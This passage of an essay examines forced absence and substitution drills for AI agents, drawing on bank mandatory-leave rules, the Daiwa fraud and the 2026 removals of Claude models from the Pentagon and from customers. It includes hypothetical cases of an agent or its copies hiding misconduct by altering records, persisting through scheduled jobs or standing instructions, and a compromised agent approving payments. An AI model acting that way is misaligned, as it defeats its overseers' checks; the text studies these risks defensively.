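# Forced rotation, mandatory absence and substitution drills for AI agents

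## What forced substitution is and what it is meant to reveal

Forced substitution is a management practice in which an organization takes a worker off a job for a planned period and has someone else do the work. Banks use it to catch fraud. Software companies do something similar when they deliberately switch off working machines to see what else stops. Managers in both fields suspect that some problems stay hidden while the same person or system stays in place, and they would rather find them at a time they choose. The same reasoning could apply to AI agents, now that organizations give them long-running jobs.

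Suppose an AI agent has handled a firm's supplier payments for a year. It reads invoices, matches them to orders, answers suppliers' emails and queues the transfers. Then, one Friday evening, the provider withdraws the model, or the firm finds a security hole and shuts the agent off. On Monday, someone can presumably still log in to the bank, but it is less certain that anyone knows that one supplier always bills in two parts, or that another's invoices have to wait for an email from the warehouse. If some of the payments should never have gone out, Monday may be the first time anyone else looks at them.

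An *AI agent* is an AI model plus the software, tools, access rights and stored memory that let it carry out tasks over many steps. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five foreign counterparts, lists similar components: a model, external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows. A firm can replace one of these components and keep the others, so "replacing the agent" may mean installing a new model with the old memory or starting from scratch.

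The agent that normally holds the role is the *incumbent*. Whatever takes over is the *stand-in*, which may be a fresh copy, another model, simpler software or a person. During a *forced absence*, the organization keeps the incumbent from its role and from any influence on it. Cutting off a software agent's influence takes some care, because the agent may have a service account, several access tokens and scheduled jobs. UC Today's *AI Agent Offboarding* (2026), a trade-press guide to retiring agents, warns of "zombie" agents that have officially left but whose credentials still work. A *substitution drill* is a planned, temporary swap of incumbent for stand-in, made to learn what is lost in the swap and what it reveals. *Rotation* is the planned, repeated reassignment of a role to a different holder.

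*Replacement cost* is what the organization loses by changing who holds a role. It consists of the set-up work, the shortfall while the successor learns, and any lasting gap. *Concealed dependence* exists when the organization relies on an incumbent in ways it discovers only after the incumbent is gone.

### Where the practice comes from

The US deposit insurer, the FDIC, advises banks to keep officers and employees away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, and the Federal Reserve has its own guidance. Sourcegraph, a software company, explains in a short history of the rule that a fraudster has to produce fake records and reconcile them with the bank's real ones almost constantly, so a colleague who takes over the job is likely to find them.

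Fraud examiners also recommend job rotation, which moves people between posts on a schedule so that someone new sees their predecessor's work. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that regulators have another reason to rotate staff, because an overseer who deals with the same firms for years may come to think like them.

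In chaos engineering, software engineers deliberately shut down a server to see whether the backup takes over, fix what failed, and repeat the test. Some companies even plan outages of live services. A "game day" also involves the staff. *Game Days for Agents* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, describes it as a scheduled exercise in which the usual on-call team handles a deliberate fault with its usual dashboards and procedures.

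### Misconduct and concealed dependence

Banks make clerks take leave to uncover misconduct, while engineers shut down servers to find hidden dependence on them. A drill for an AI agent can look for either, but the two may be hard to tell apart during the drill. If a company calls to ask where its usual payment is, it may be a genuine supplier on terms that nobody wrote down, or it may never have had a right to the money.

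Catching misconduct and measuring dependence call for different drills. To catch misconduct, the firm needs a stand-in that is independent of the incumbent. A fresh copy of the same model may make the same choices for the same reasons, and a stand-in that works from the incumbent's notes may find an explanation there for every odd payment. The stand-in should work from invoices, contracts and bank records, and the incumbent should have no chance to remove evidence beforehand. To measure dependence, the firm should use the stand-in it would have in an emergency and give it the incumbent's notes, which would still be available in most emergencies. A misconduct drill has to run past the point when the incumbent would need to act to keep the misconduct hidden, while a dependence drill has to run long enough to include infrequent tasks, such as closing the books at the end of a quarter.

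A firm that wants both answers from one drill therefore has to decide whether to give the stand-in the notes. If it does, it learns roughly what a real swap would cost but little about whether the notes are accurate. If it doesn't, it gets an independent check of the payments but overestimates the cost of a swap.

These problems can also make each other worse. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted identity. The misconduct is an outsider's, but the trust built up around the agent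 hides it. A substitute without that tool would probably have approved different payments, and misconduct drills are meant to reveal that kind of difference.

### Why the replacement cost matters

Call the replacement cost R, and suppose that a rival agent would do the job better or more cheaply by g dollars a week. Over H weeks the change brings in g × H and costs R. It pays for itself within that time only if g is greater than R/H, and below that line a sensible manager keeps the incumbent. With R = $52,000 and a horizon of a year, the line is at $1,000 a week. The incumbent can be worse than its rival by that much, week after week, and still keep the job. (R here stands for the one-off losses. A gap that never closes comes off g instead.)

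A provider can raise its price within that slack, or the quality of the work can decline. A manager who has begun to doubt the agent's conduct faces the same calculation, in which R counts against replacing it. The required advantage is larger over a short horizon, so a firm that expects to change models again in 13 weeks needs an advantage of $4,000 a week for the same swap to pay off.

Costs of this order are plausible. Two engineers at an assumed $5,200 a week each cost $52,000 over five weeks, and many swaps take about that long. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reported an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the surrounding application. Of that group, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more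 of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% described it as close to a configuration change. For 45%, the company either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model. The survey measured time, not money, and did not establish which parts needed the rework, so it supports the general size of R better than any particular figure.

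Most firms do not know their own R, so they may keep a poor agent too long because they overestimate it, or start replacing an agent and discover partway through that they underestimated it.

### How the cost grows unnoticed

The payments firm becomes dependent on the agent without anyone deciding that it should, starting with exceptions. Someone in purchasing emails the agent to hold a certain supplier's invoices, the agent stores the instruction, and the person moves to another department. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that an agent stores the instruction but not its purpose, and keeps acting on it after the person who had the purpose has left. A more capable stand-in does not solve this. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) draws on studies of software developers joining new teams, where the main obstacle is unwritten knowledge rather than technical set-up, and argues that an agent without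 the organization's context is in the same position.

*The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model* (2026) describes a developer's work on a single application under five model configurations in three weeks. The project's instructions ban database triggers, which are small routines that a database runs automatically whenever a record changes. The ban dates from a night when triggers kept putting new dates on old records while the developer was trying to repair them. The code contains no record of that night, and the developer expects that any new model would write the same trigger again if the rule were not in a file it has to read.

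Written instructions help some models more than others, though. With the same repository and instructions, one model delivered a feature and the required paperwork in two commits (saved sets of changes). Another, on a similar task, supplied the paperwork only after the automatic checks had failed, and its slowest piece of work that month took 23 commits. This is one person's experience without a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a complete manual would not reduce R to zero.

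Some of what the incumbent has stored is also in a form that suits the incumbent. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Kimberly Bloomston of the software company 6sense lists what is hardest to move: models with extra training on the company's own data, the numerical indexes that software uses to look up documents, prompts that fit one model's quirks, and past evaluations. Marshall reports that PayPal decided to do less of that extra training, partly because it must be repeated for each new model. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) makes a related argument that consumers have to start over if they leave an AI system that holds years of their history. A firm is better placed if it owns its agent's memory files and another model can use them well.

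Other systems then come to depend on how the agent behaves. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the storage company Box, told Marshall that engineers tailor their software to the model they started with, and a new model may act differently. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) makes the same point about tests, knowledge bases and staff skills. At the payments firm, a cash forecast may assume that the queue is complete by four o'clock, and a second agent may treat the word "cleared" as proof that somebody checked.

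People adapt as well. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models workers who copy their more successful peers and lose skill while they rely on AI. Experts adopt AI once it earns them more than working unaided, but a population that already relies on it returns to unaided work only if some holdouts relearn enough before they switch. A temporary advantage for AI can lock the group into using it if the advantage lasts long enough, and it needs less time when skills fade faster. The model assumes identical workers and has not been calibrated against data, so it gives a reason to look for the effect but no estimate of its size.

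All this may get cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents can take over the measurable labour of switching, such as matching data formats and testing connections, and that lasting lock-in comes only from context that a customer cannot export or from counterparties who refuse to move. That seems about half right for the payments firm. A coding agent can rebuild the link to the bank, but it may miss an exception that nobody recorded. The October survey also suggests that most companies had not seen any such savings by late 2026.

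### What others have proposed and tried

As of early December 2026, no organization appears to have published the results of a substitution drill on an AI agent, in which the agent is deliberately removed from a working role to find out what is lost or exposed when something else takes its place. There is a fair amount of advice, and a UC Today guide comes closest to describing such a drill. It tells companies to ask what would break if they turned the agent off today, then to remove it from a low-risk workflow for a week and watch where people hesitate because they assumed the agent was handling the task. If the fallback fails immediately, the company relies too much on the agent and needs to fix that. The exercise is meant to prepare for retiring the agent, and the guide reports no company that has done it.

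Engineers' advice is mostly about faults. A post on tianpan.co suggests silently routing an agent's work to a weaker or older model to see who notices. The worrying result is that nothing on the dashboard changes. The post also warns that the same fault can produce a different failure each time, so a single drill is only one sample. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, part of the cloud provider's guidance on agents, recommends fault injection at least monthly and game days every quarter. It also recommends writing down the pass criteria beforehand: which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take.

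Others test the model outside the job. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes a method that replaces an agent's model while keeping its external state the same. It then scores the agent's decisions against known correct answers and through an independent judge, to avoid relying on the agent's own account. 6sense keeps a bank of tests for a similar purpose, according to IT Brew. Such tests can catch a model that decides differently, but they are unlikely to reveal a supplier arrangement that nobody thought to include.

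Idowu and colleagues propose applying staff rotation to AI by having operators rotate model versions, partners and overseers to break up collusion between agents. They have not tested this. In discussing penalties, they also point out that a developer can copy or slightly alter an agent at almost no cost, and that it is unclear when the result counts as a different agent. Rotation faces the same problem.

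The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (2022) already requires financial firms to test and periodically review their plans for leaving technology suppliers, and to identify alternatives. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that handle money. It proposes keeping spending mandates in a system separate from the model, so that a firm can change the model without changing who may approve what. It also says that firms must assess substitutability instead of assuming it.

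Some proposals are much larger. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. This would test the switch, but five minutes is too short to show much about dependence. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* examines whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, and works through a hypothetical exercise at a chemical plant. *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes that regulators require a tested way to switch from a dangerous model to a weaker, more trusted one. Its author says the idea took about 15 hours' thought.

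Two related proposals keep the agent in place and test or train the people who work with it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving staff deliberately wrong AI advice to see whether they catch it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving workers between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

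Reported experience comes from organizations and individuals who changed models for other reasons, such as better performance or, with the five configurations in three weeks, exhausted credits. Many firms would have trouble listing the agents they might rotate out. *Who Can Say No?* cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organizations had found unapproved agents running on their systems, while about 20% had a set procedure for permanently shutting agents down. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough.

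## Two unrehearsed replacements of AI models in 2026

There are no published drills, so the closest evidence comes from organizations that outsiders forced to give up an AI model. These cases avoid a bias in surveys like Marshall's. A company that changes models by choice has probably picked a moment when the change looked easy or the new model looked much better, while a forced removal also affects organizations that would have kept their model. The US government forced two removals in 2026, both of models from the AI company Anthropic. The Defense Department needed about seven months to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In June, Anthropic's customers lost two Claude models that had been released three days earlier, and got them back 19 days later.

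### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic was cleared for classified systems in late 2024, before any other AI company. By the summer of 2025 it had a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In mid-February 2026 the military was still using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI only on unclassified networks.

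Claude's most important role was probably in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven takes in data from many sources and helps staff identify places of military interest. Two people familiar with the matter told Jeans and Stone of Reuters, who published their report on March 4, that engineers had used Claude to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. One of the two said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software.

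Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude was closer to a chatbot there than to an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software, turned information into readable summaries, and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. The department was so replacing one component of tools that people operated. Removing an agent with a year of stored exceptions, like the one at the payments firm, might leave a different kind of gap.

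The Pentagon's leaders noticed their dependence in January 2026. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) retells the account of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic has described the question as routine, but Michael began to wonder what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during the next raid. He raised this with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the leadership realized that it had no alternative. This was an unusually simple case of concealed dependence, since anyone with the list of models authorized for classified work could have seen that it had only one entry.

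### From the order to the last day

The two sides then disagreed over terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not agree to its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that bars contractors from using its models in military work.

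Nobody seems to have known how long the removal would take. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple, and the magazine estimated that the swap itself would take minutes. A senior official had warned in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that disentangling the military from Claude would be an enormous pain. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the tools then used in operations in Iran. Users inside the department gave the longest estimate, up to 18 months, in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*.

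Parts of the military moved at different speeds. A Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton on March 20 that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by September 1. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) called that date earlier than the Pentagon's, so the department may have had more than one deadline.

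On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 a Pentagon official said that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which follows a BBC report, Hegseth's deadline was the end of August, and nobody has explained why the department missed it.

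That statement came 220 days, or a little over seven months, after the order. The users' figure of 18 months was more than twice that long, and the official figure of six months was about five weeks too short.

### Conflicting accounts of Maven and the substitutes

Michael also said in September that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, mostly anonymous former defense officials and contractors, disagree. According to Genbeta's summary of their account, the military used Claude until late September for research, analysis and intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran, and Claude was still inside Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the same BBC report, dates the end of this use to early October. One former official told the BBC that such systems are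 not "plug and play" and are painful to remove once integrated.

Both accounts could be true if "moved" meant that Maven's main workflows ran on another model by default while some users could still use Claude. That is a guess, and neither side has published a list of systems with dates. Each side also had a stake in the answer, since Michael had led the negotiations that broke down and contractors who had built on Claude had reason to stress how hard it was to remove.

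Opinions of the substitutes differ in much the same way. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on October 11 that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the successors he named, which are models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Sankar added that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so he was describing a feature his company sells.

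Staff had been less happy in March. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that Pentagon employees, former officials and contractors thought Claude superior to the alternatives and did not want to give it up. In September, one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home did the work of four hours on government systems. This 12-fold difference does not isolate the effect of changing models, because the official was comparing a home computer with GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform. The official complained that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox, and Claude would have had the same limits on that platform. Another official there was using the platform's AI for everything possible and had told staff to run every product through it at least once.

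None of these people reported a measurement, such as how often analysts had to correct the output before and after the change. "No operational impact" probably means nothing stopped. It would not rule out a problem Kahn expected in the early stages, that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

### Why it took seven months

The dependence that had built up since 2024 may help explain the seven months, but several other things were also slowing the department down.

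Buying a replacement took very little time. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had Defense Department contracts, and xAI won approval for classified settings in the same week as Trump's order, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Google had not yet been approved for them in early March, but the department had two other suppliers. The users who expected the switch to take 18 months also attributed little of that time to procurement.

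Security approval looks like a bigger obstacle. Any replacement has to pass strict reviews before it can be used on a classified system, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Stanley's forecast that more than a month would pass before the first move also fits approval and installation better than rebuilding workflows, which can only start once the new model is available.

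Approval and dependence are hard to separate, however. Clearing a model does not clear every system that uses it, and the users' estimate in Capacity included revalidating the systems that depended on Claude. Suppose a team has to move ten workflows one after another, and each takes two weeks to rebuild and six weeks to approve. The job takes 80 weeks, but it would have taken eight if only one workflow had been built on Claude. An observer would still blame the reviewers, because reviews account for 60 of the 80 weeks.

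The war with Iran may also have delayed the replacement. According to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the order came on the eve of the attack, and Ma reported a week later that the military was still using Claude there. Commanders had an obvious reason to keep a working tool until they trusted another. If that caused the delay, Maven should have been among the last systems to change, which is roughly what the BBC's sources describe. But by Michael's account, Maven changed months before the rest. In that case, neither the war nor the depth of integration can explain the final part of the delay, because few systems had more built around Claude than Maven did. Identifying the cause therefore depends largely on when Maven changed, which only the department's records can settle.

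Some of the delay was deliberate. Air Force Times reported that some users were stalling and others were preparing to go back to Claude, because they expected the two sides to settle. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and the Pentagon announced the end of the replacement ten days later. The ruling may have ended the stalling, but two weeks before it Michael had already predicted that the replacement would finish at about the time it did. Stalling seems to explain the delay in the spring better than the delay in September.

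The substitutes were also improving. In February an official conceded to Axios that quick replacement would be difficult because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications. By September Michael was praising new versions of ChatGPT. If both were right, the department spent part of the seven months waiting for a better substitute, and the same swap would have been harder in March.

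If dependence had been concentrated in a few systems that were hard to move, the last part of the move should have been slower than the rest. The first 90% took 195 days from the order, or about 22 days for each tenth, and the last tenth took at most 25 days. Counting from mid-April, the earliest that Stanley thought the move could begin, the pace up to September was about 16 days for each tenth, so the last tenth may have been somewhat slower. Neither comparison shows any sign of systems that nobody could move, but both are rough because Michael's 90% was a round number and he did not say what he was counting.

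Reworking the systems an organization has built around a model can plausibly take weeks by itself. It did for most of the companies in Marshall's survey that had changed models, and presumably few of them were operating in wartime or had to clear software for secret networks. The Pentagon had many such systems, and each required a slow review. Accumulated dependence was probably a large part of why there was so much to review, but the public record does not support attributing all seven months to it.

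### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second removal was much more abrupt. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models, on June 9. The US Commerce Department used export controls to force their withdrawal on June 12, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Both models returned on July 1. Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout.

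Detailed public accounts of what customers did in those 19 days are hard to find, but no customer had used the new models for more than three days, which limits what they could have lost. Most of their prompts, tests and habits would still have suited the older Claude model they had been running the week before, so going back should have been easy for anyone who had kept the old configuration. The likely exceptions are customers who had signed up specifically for the new models, or who had a long task under way on June 12 that the older model could not finish.

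Few customers had a financial reason to switch to another provider. If replacement cost $52,000, as assumed earlier, and a customer would return to Anthropic as soon as the new models did, a rival's model would have had to be worth about $19,000 a week more than the older Claude model to cover the move over 19 days, even before the cost of moving back. But customers did not know on June 12 that the absence would last 19 days. Someone who expected it to be permanent might sensibly have started to move, and then regretted it on July 1.

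The episode lasted longer than the two-week absence that US regulators recommend for bank staff, and it included June 30, when many firms close their books for the quarter. A forced absence of that length might have revealed a lot if the agent had held its job for a year. But no firm had ever closed a quarter with Fable 5, so none could discover that it needed the model to do so.

The withdrawal was more useful for measuring the new models' advantage over the older one. A customer who kept records had results from the older model up to June 8, from the new one for three days, from the older one again for 19 days, and from the new one after July 1. If quality rose, fell and rose again on similar tasks, the model was the likely cause. A single change of model is weaker evidence, because something else may have changed in the same week. The customer's records would give an estimate of g, the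 weekly advantage of one model over another, but would add little to what is known about R. The Pentagon cannot make this comparison because it had no comparable return to Claude.

### What forced exits can tell about replacement cost

A model in place since late 2024 took seven months to remove, while models in place for three days were apparently removed without much trouble. The comparison doesn't show that dependence caused the difference, because the June customers also had a fallback already running at the same provider and good reason to hope that the new models would come back. Most of them needed no security clearance for the fallback. Any of these would have made the June removal easier even if the new models had been in place for a year.

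The two events also tested different things. The Pentagon phased out Claude, which kept working while staff prepared its successors. The 220 days therefore measure how long a large organization took to migrate while it could still use Claude to cover any gap. In June, customers did lose access, but to a model they depended on very little. Neither event shows what happens when an organization abruptly loses a model it has relied on for a year, which is what the payments firm has most reason to fear.

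Elapsed time is a poor measure of the work and money a replacement takes. A team may spend most of seven months waiting for a review, or it may work nights. Deadlines also distort elapsed time, since people given six months tend to use them. The Pentagon has not said how many people worked on the removal or what Palantir spent on rebuilding Maven, and the $200 million contract limits what the department would pay for Claude, which does not show what removing it cost. The case does set an upper limit on the time needed. The Pentagon could replace a deeply embedded model in a little over seven months, under wartime conditions and with some of its own staff resisting. An official who says that a similar move would take 18 months should have to explain why.

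Neither removal was meant to uncover misconduct. A new model in Maven might have flagged different sites from the same images, and those differences would have been worth studying whichever model was right. Nobody has reported comparing the two models' results.

### What a rehearsal could have found earlier

The Pentagon could have learned without a drill that it had only one authorized model, simply by asking at a meeting in 2025. It could then have started clearing a second supplier a year before the dispute. Michael himself told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the department's quarrel with Anthropic, because any one model may fall behind.

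A drill would have helped with the questions that drew such different answers in March. The military was already using ChatGPT and Gemini on unclassified networks, so engineers could have rebuilt an unclassified copy of one Maven workflow on either of them and recorded which prompts failed and how long the repairs took. They could then have sent the rebuilt version through security review and timed that separately. Even one trial would have shown whether the rebuilding or the review took longer, and therefore whether to hire engineers or reviewers. It would also have given the department a better basis for a deadline than the negotiations, which seem to have produced the six-month figure.

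Taking Claude away from one team of analysts for a week would instead have tested whether people could still do the work. Sankar's description of strike planning suggests the test might have gone badly. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week, that is 4,000 hours of work against four. The figures come from a vendor and describe AI in general, but if they are even roughly right, the department no longer had enough staff to return to its old methods. It would have been better to discover that through a drill in a quiet week in 2025 than by having a model stop responding during a raid.

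Some Pentagon staff put off the change because they expected Claude to return. A rehearsal could have led to the same delay, because everyone in a drill knows that the incumbent model is coming back. People can postpone the hard tasks for a week and report that they managed well, so whoever runs the drill needs to count postponed work as well as completed work.

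## Choosing the roles and the length of the absence

How much a drill reveals depends heavily on which role the organization picks and how long the drill lasts. People can put off an awkward task for a week, but few can put off three months of them. Bank regulators have had rules on both role and length for decades. *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (Schemering, 1996), a Federal Reserve letter numbered SR 96-37, gives a detailed American version. The Fed's October 2025 revision of the attached guidance only removed references to reputational risk.

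### What the Federal Reserve asks of banks

A fraudster has to maintain the false records, so most of the policy's clauses block ways of staying involved in the work while officially on leave.

A bank first decides which positions are sensitive. It should consider all employees but concentrate on those who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or access its books, or get others to do these things. Schemering singles out trading and wire transfer, particularly where the same people also reconcile the accounts. Someone who can move money and change the record can hide a theft without an accomplice.

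People in these positions should be away for at least two consecutive weeks, because an employee who takes ten separate days off can repair the records in between. The absence must also last until all pending transactions have cleared, even if that takes longer. Until then, a pending transaction can explain a gap in the accounts, because it isn't yet settled whether the money will arrive.

Someone else has to do the absent employee's daily work, which is how unusual activity comes to light. Schemering calls this clause the most important. Matsunaga (1985), in *Two-Week Absence Policy*, had already explained why in a letter for California's bank regulator. An embezzler has to answer customers' questions as well as manipulate records, and if nobody takes over the desk, the questions simply wait for the embezzler to come back. (Who or what should take over from an AI agent is a separate choice.)

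The bank must also cut the employee's remote access to systems and records. In a letter excerpted by Newsday, New York's regulator required absent staff to be "off-site and off-line". Colleagues may not carry out the absent employee's instructions either, because the employee could otherwise do by phone what they would have done by logging in.

Management can grant exceptions, but it has to document them and tell the internal auditors. Schemering does not give the reason, but a dishonest employee would want to be too important to replace. Auditors should also check that the bank follows the policy and look for loopholes in it. Smaller banks may rotate assignments continuously if required leave would be too much of a burden.

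The Reserve Bank of India (2025) has stricter rules. Every year, banks must send staff in sensitive positions on leave without warning for at least 10 consecutive working days, and during that time may give them access only to ordinary company email. If someone doesn't take the leave, for whatever reason, auditors must comprehensively examine that person's decisions and transactions. This seems better than just filing a waiver.

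### Daiwa and the legal weight of the policy

Schemering wrote in response to "recent events involving significant trading losses caused by illegal activities", without naming any. The most likely are the losses at Daiwa, a Japanese bank that US regulators had ordered out of the country a little over a year earlier. Daiwa acknowledged in the Federal Reserve's *In the Matter of The Daiwa Bank, Limited* (1995) that unauthorized trading of US government bonds had cost its New York branch about $1.1 billion.

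The trader, Toshihide Iguchi, took few vacations in 11 years, and then only for several days at a time, according to Time's *A Blown Billion*. Prosecutors accused him of 30,000 unauthorized transactions, an average of about 50 a week, so the scheme probably could not have continued for two weeks without him. He also did the accounting for his own trades. Fed chairman Alan Greenspan testified that examiners had told Daiwa to separate the two jobs, the Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1995) reported. The branch's managers replied in writing that they had done so, but they left the arrangement unchanged.

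That last detail comes from *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks* by FDIC chairman Helfer (1995). She also described the FDIC's own vacation policy, which calls for the same uninterrupted two weeks for the same reason. Examiners inspected Daiwa's FDIC-insured subsidiary ten times between 1984 and 1994 and several times criticized its managers for not following such a policy. The subsidiary was hiding about $97 million in trading losses from the 1980s. Mandatory leave might not have been enough to expose them, however, because senior managers helped falsify the records, and a stand-in who found a discrepancy could have reported it to a manager who already knew.

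The two-week absence is advice, so examiners could do little more than criticize a bank that ignored it. Matsunaga conceded in 1985 that no California statute required it, though she warned that a breach could lead to regulatory action. The Federal Reserve (2021) has since confirmed in a formal rule that supervisory guidance lacks the force of law and that the Fed does not take enforcement action based on it. In the April *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told Fed examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to give too much attention to procedures and documentation. A bank that lets one wire-transfer clerk skip the leave will now probably receive a nonbinding comment, unless the lapse threatens serious harm. India's central bank, by contrast, issued its directions under statutory powers.

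All of these rules are about employees. If a bank uses an AI agent to handle its wire transfers, none of the rules clearly requires the agent to be absent, so the bank would have to impose the absence itself.

### What it takes to make an agent absent

Sending a clerk home removes most of the clerk's influence at once. But an agent acts whenever an email, a timer or another agent triggers it, so somebody has to switch off each of its triggers and permissions to make it absent. The right-hand column below adapts the Fed's clauses for agents. No regulator has endorsed this version.

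| Clause for bank staff | Reason | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify sensitive positions | Fraud needs authority or access to records | List every agent that can spend, sign, change records or steer another agent that can |
| At least two consecutive weeks away | Short breaks leave time for repairs | Keep all triggers and permissions off for one unbroken period, nights and weekends included |
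| Let pending transactions clear | Open items can explain a gap | Continue until every payment, order and follow-up that the incumbent started has closed |
| Someone else does the daily work | Unusual items reach a new person | Send all incoming work and queries to the stand-in, and let none of it wait for the incumbent |
| Cut remote access | The absentee could keep the concealment going | Suspend credentials and scheduled jobs, and block the incumbent from writing to shared memory |
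| Ignore the absentee's instructions | A colleague could act as a proxy | Suspend standing instructions to other agents, and remove other copies from related roles |
| Document waivers | A dishonest employee may seek one | Record who approved the waiver, why and until when, and re-check the exempt agent's work |
| Audit compliance | Managers may report controls that do not exist | Try the suspended credentials and search the logs for actions by the incumbent or its jobs |

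Suspending credentials is fairly easy once the firm has found them all, but scheduled jobs are easier to overlook. At the payments firm, the agent may have set up a job that releases a payment every Friday under the accounting system's own account. Disabling the agent's login would not stop that job. The firm has to search for jobs by who created them and let the stand-in decide which ones to run.

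*Standing instructions* can keep working even when the agent that gave them has no login. Suppose the payments agent told a second agent, which reconciles the bank statements, to treat anything marked "cleared" as already checked. The second agent stored that instruction and will follow it throughout the payments agent's absence. If the firm suspends the instruction, the second agent has to check the cleared payments itself. That means extra work and probably some false alarms, but the second agent will then be checking payments it had been accepting without review.

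*Shared memory* needs more care, because the stand-in may have good reason to read what the incumbent wrote. The firm can save a dated copy when the absence begins and decide, based on the drill's purpose, whether to show it to the stand-in. The incumbent must not be able to change the memory, including through any nightly routine that condenses its notes.

An AI agent, unlike a human employee, can have copies working in other roles. A firm that is happy with its payments agent may well use a second copy to reconcile the accounts. If both copies share a memory, the arrangement resembles Iguchi's, in which the same person made the trades and kept the books. Removing only the payments copy would leave the other able to alter the records to hide problems, so the firm should remove both for the same period, even though that makes the drill larger and more expensive. A copy that shares only the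 underlying model is less of a concern here because it has no stored instruction to protect the payments, though it may well make the same mistakes.

Agents also weaken the original rule for people. A trader on leave could keep an agent running that answers customers' questions and posts the entries needed to maintain a false balance. The clause against carrying out the absent employee's instructions arguably covers that agent, but a bank that enforces the clause only by briefing the trader's colleagues would miss it. Banks should suspend an employee's agents along with the employee's login.

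### How long the absence should last

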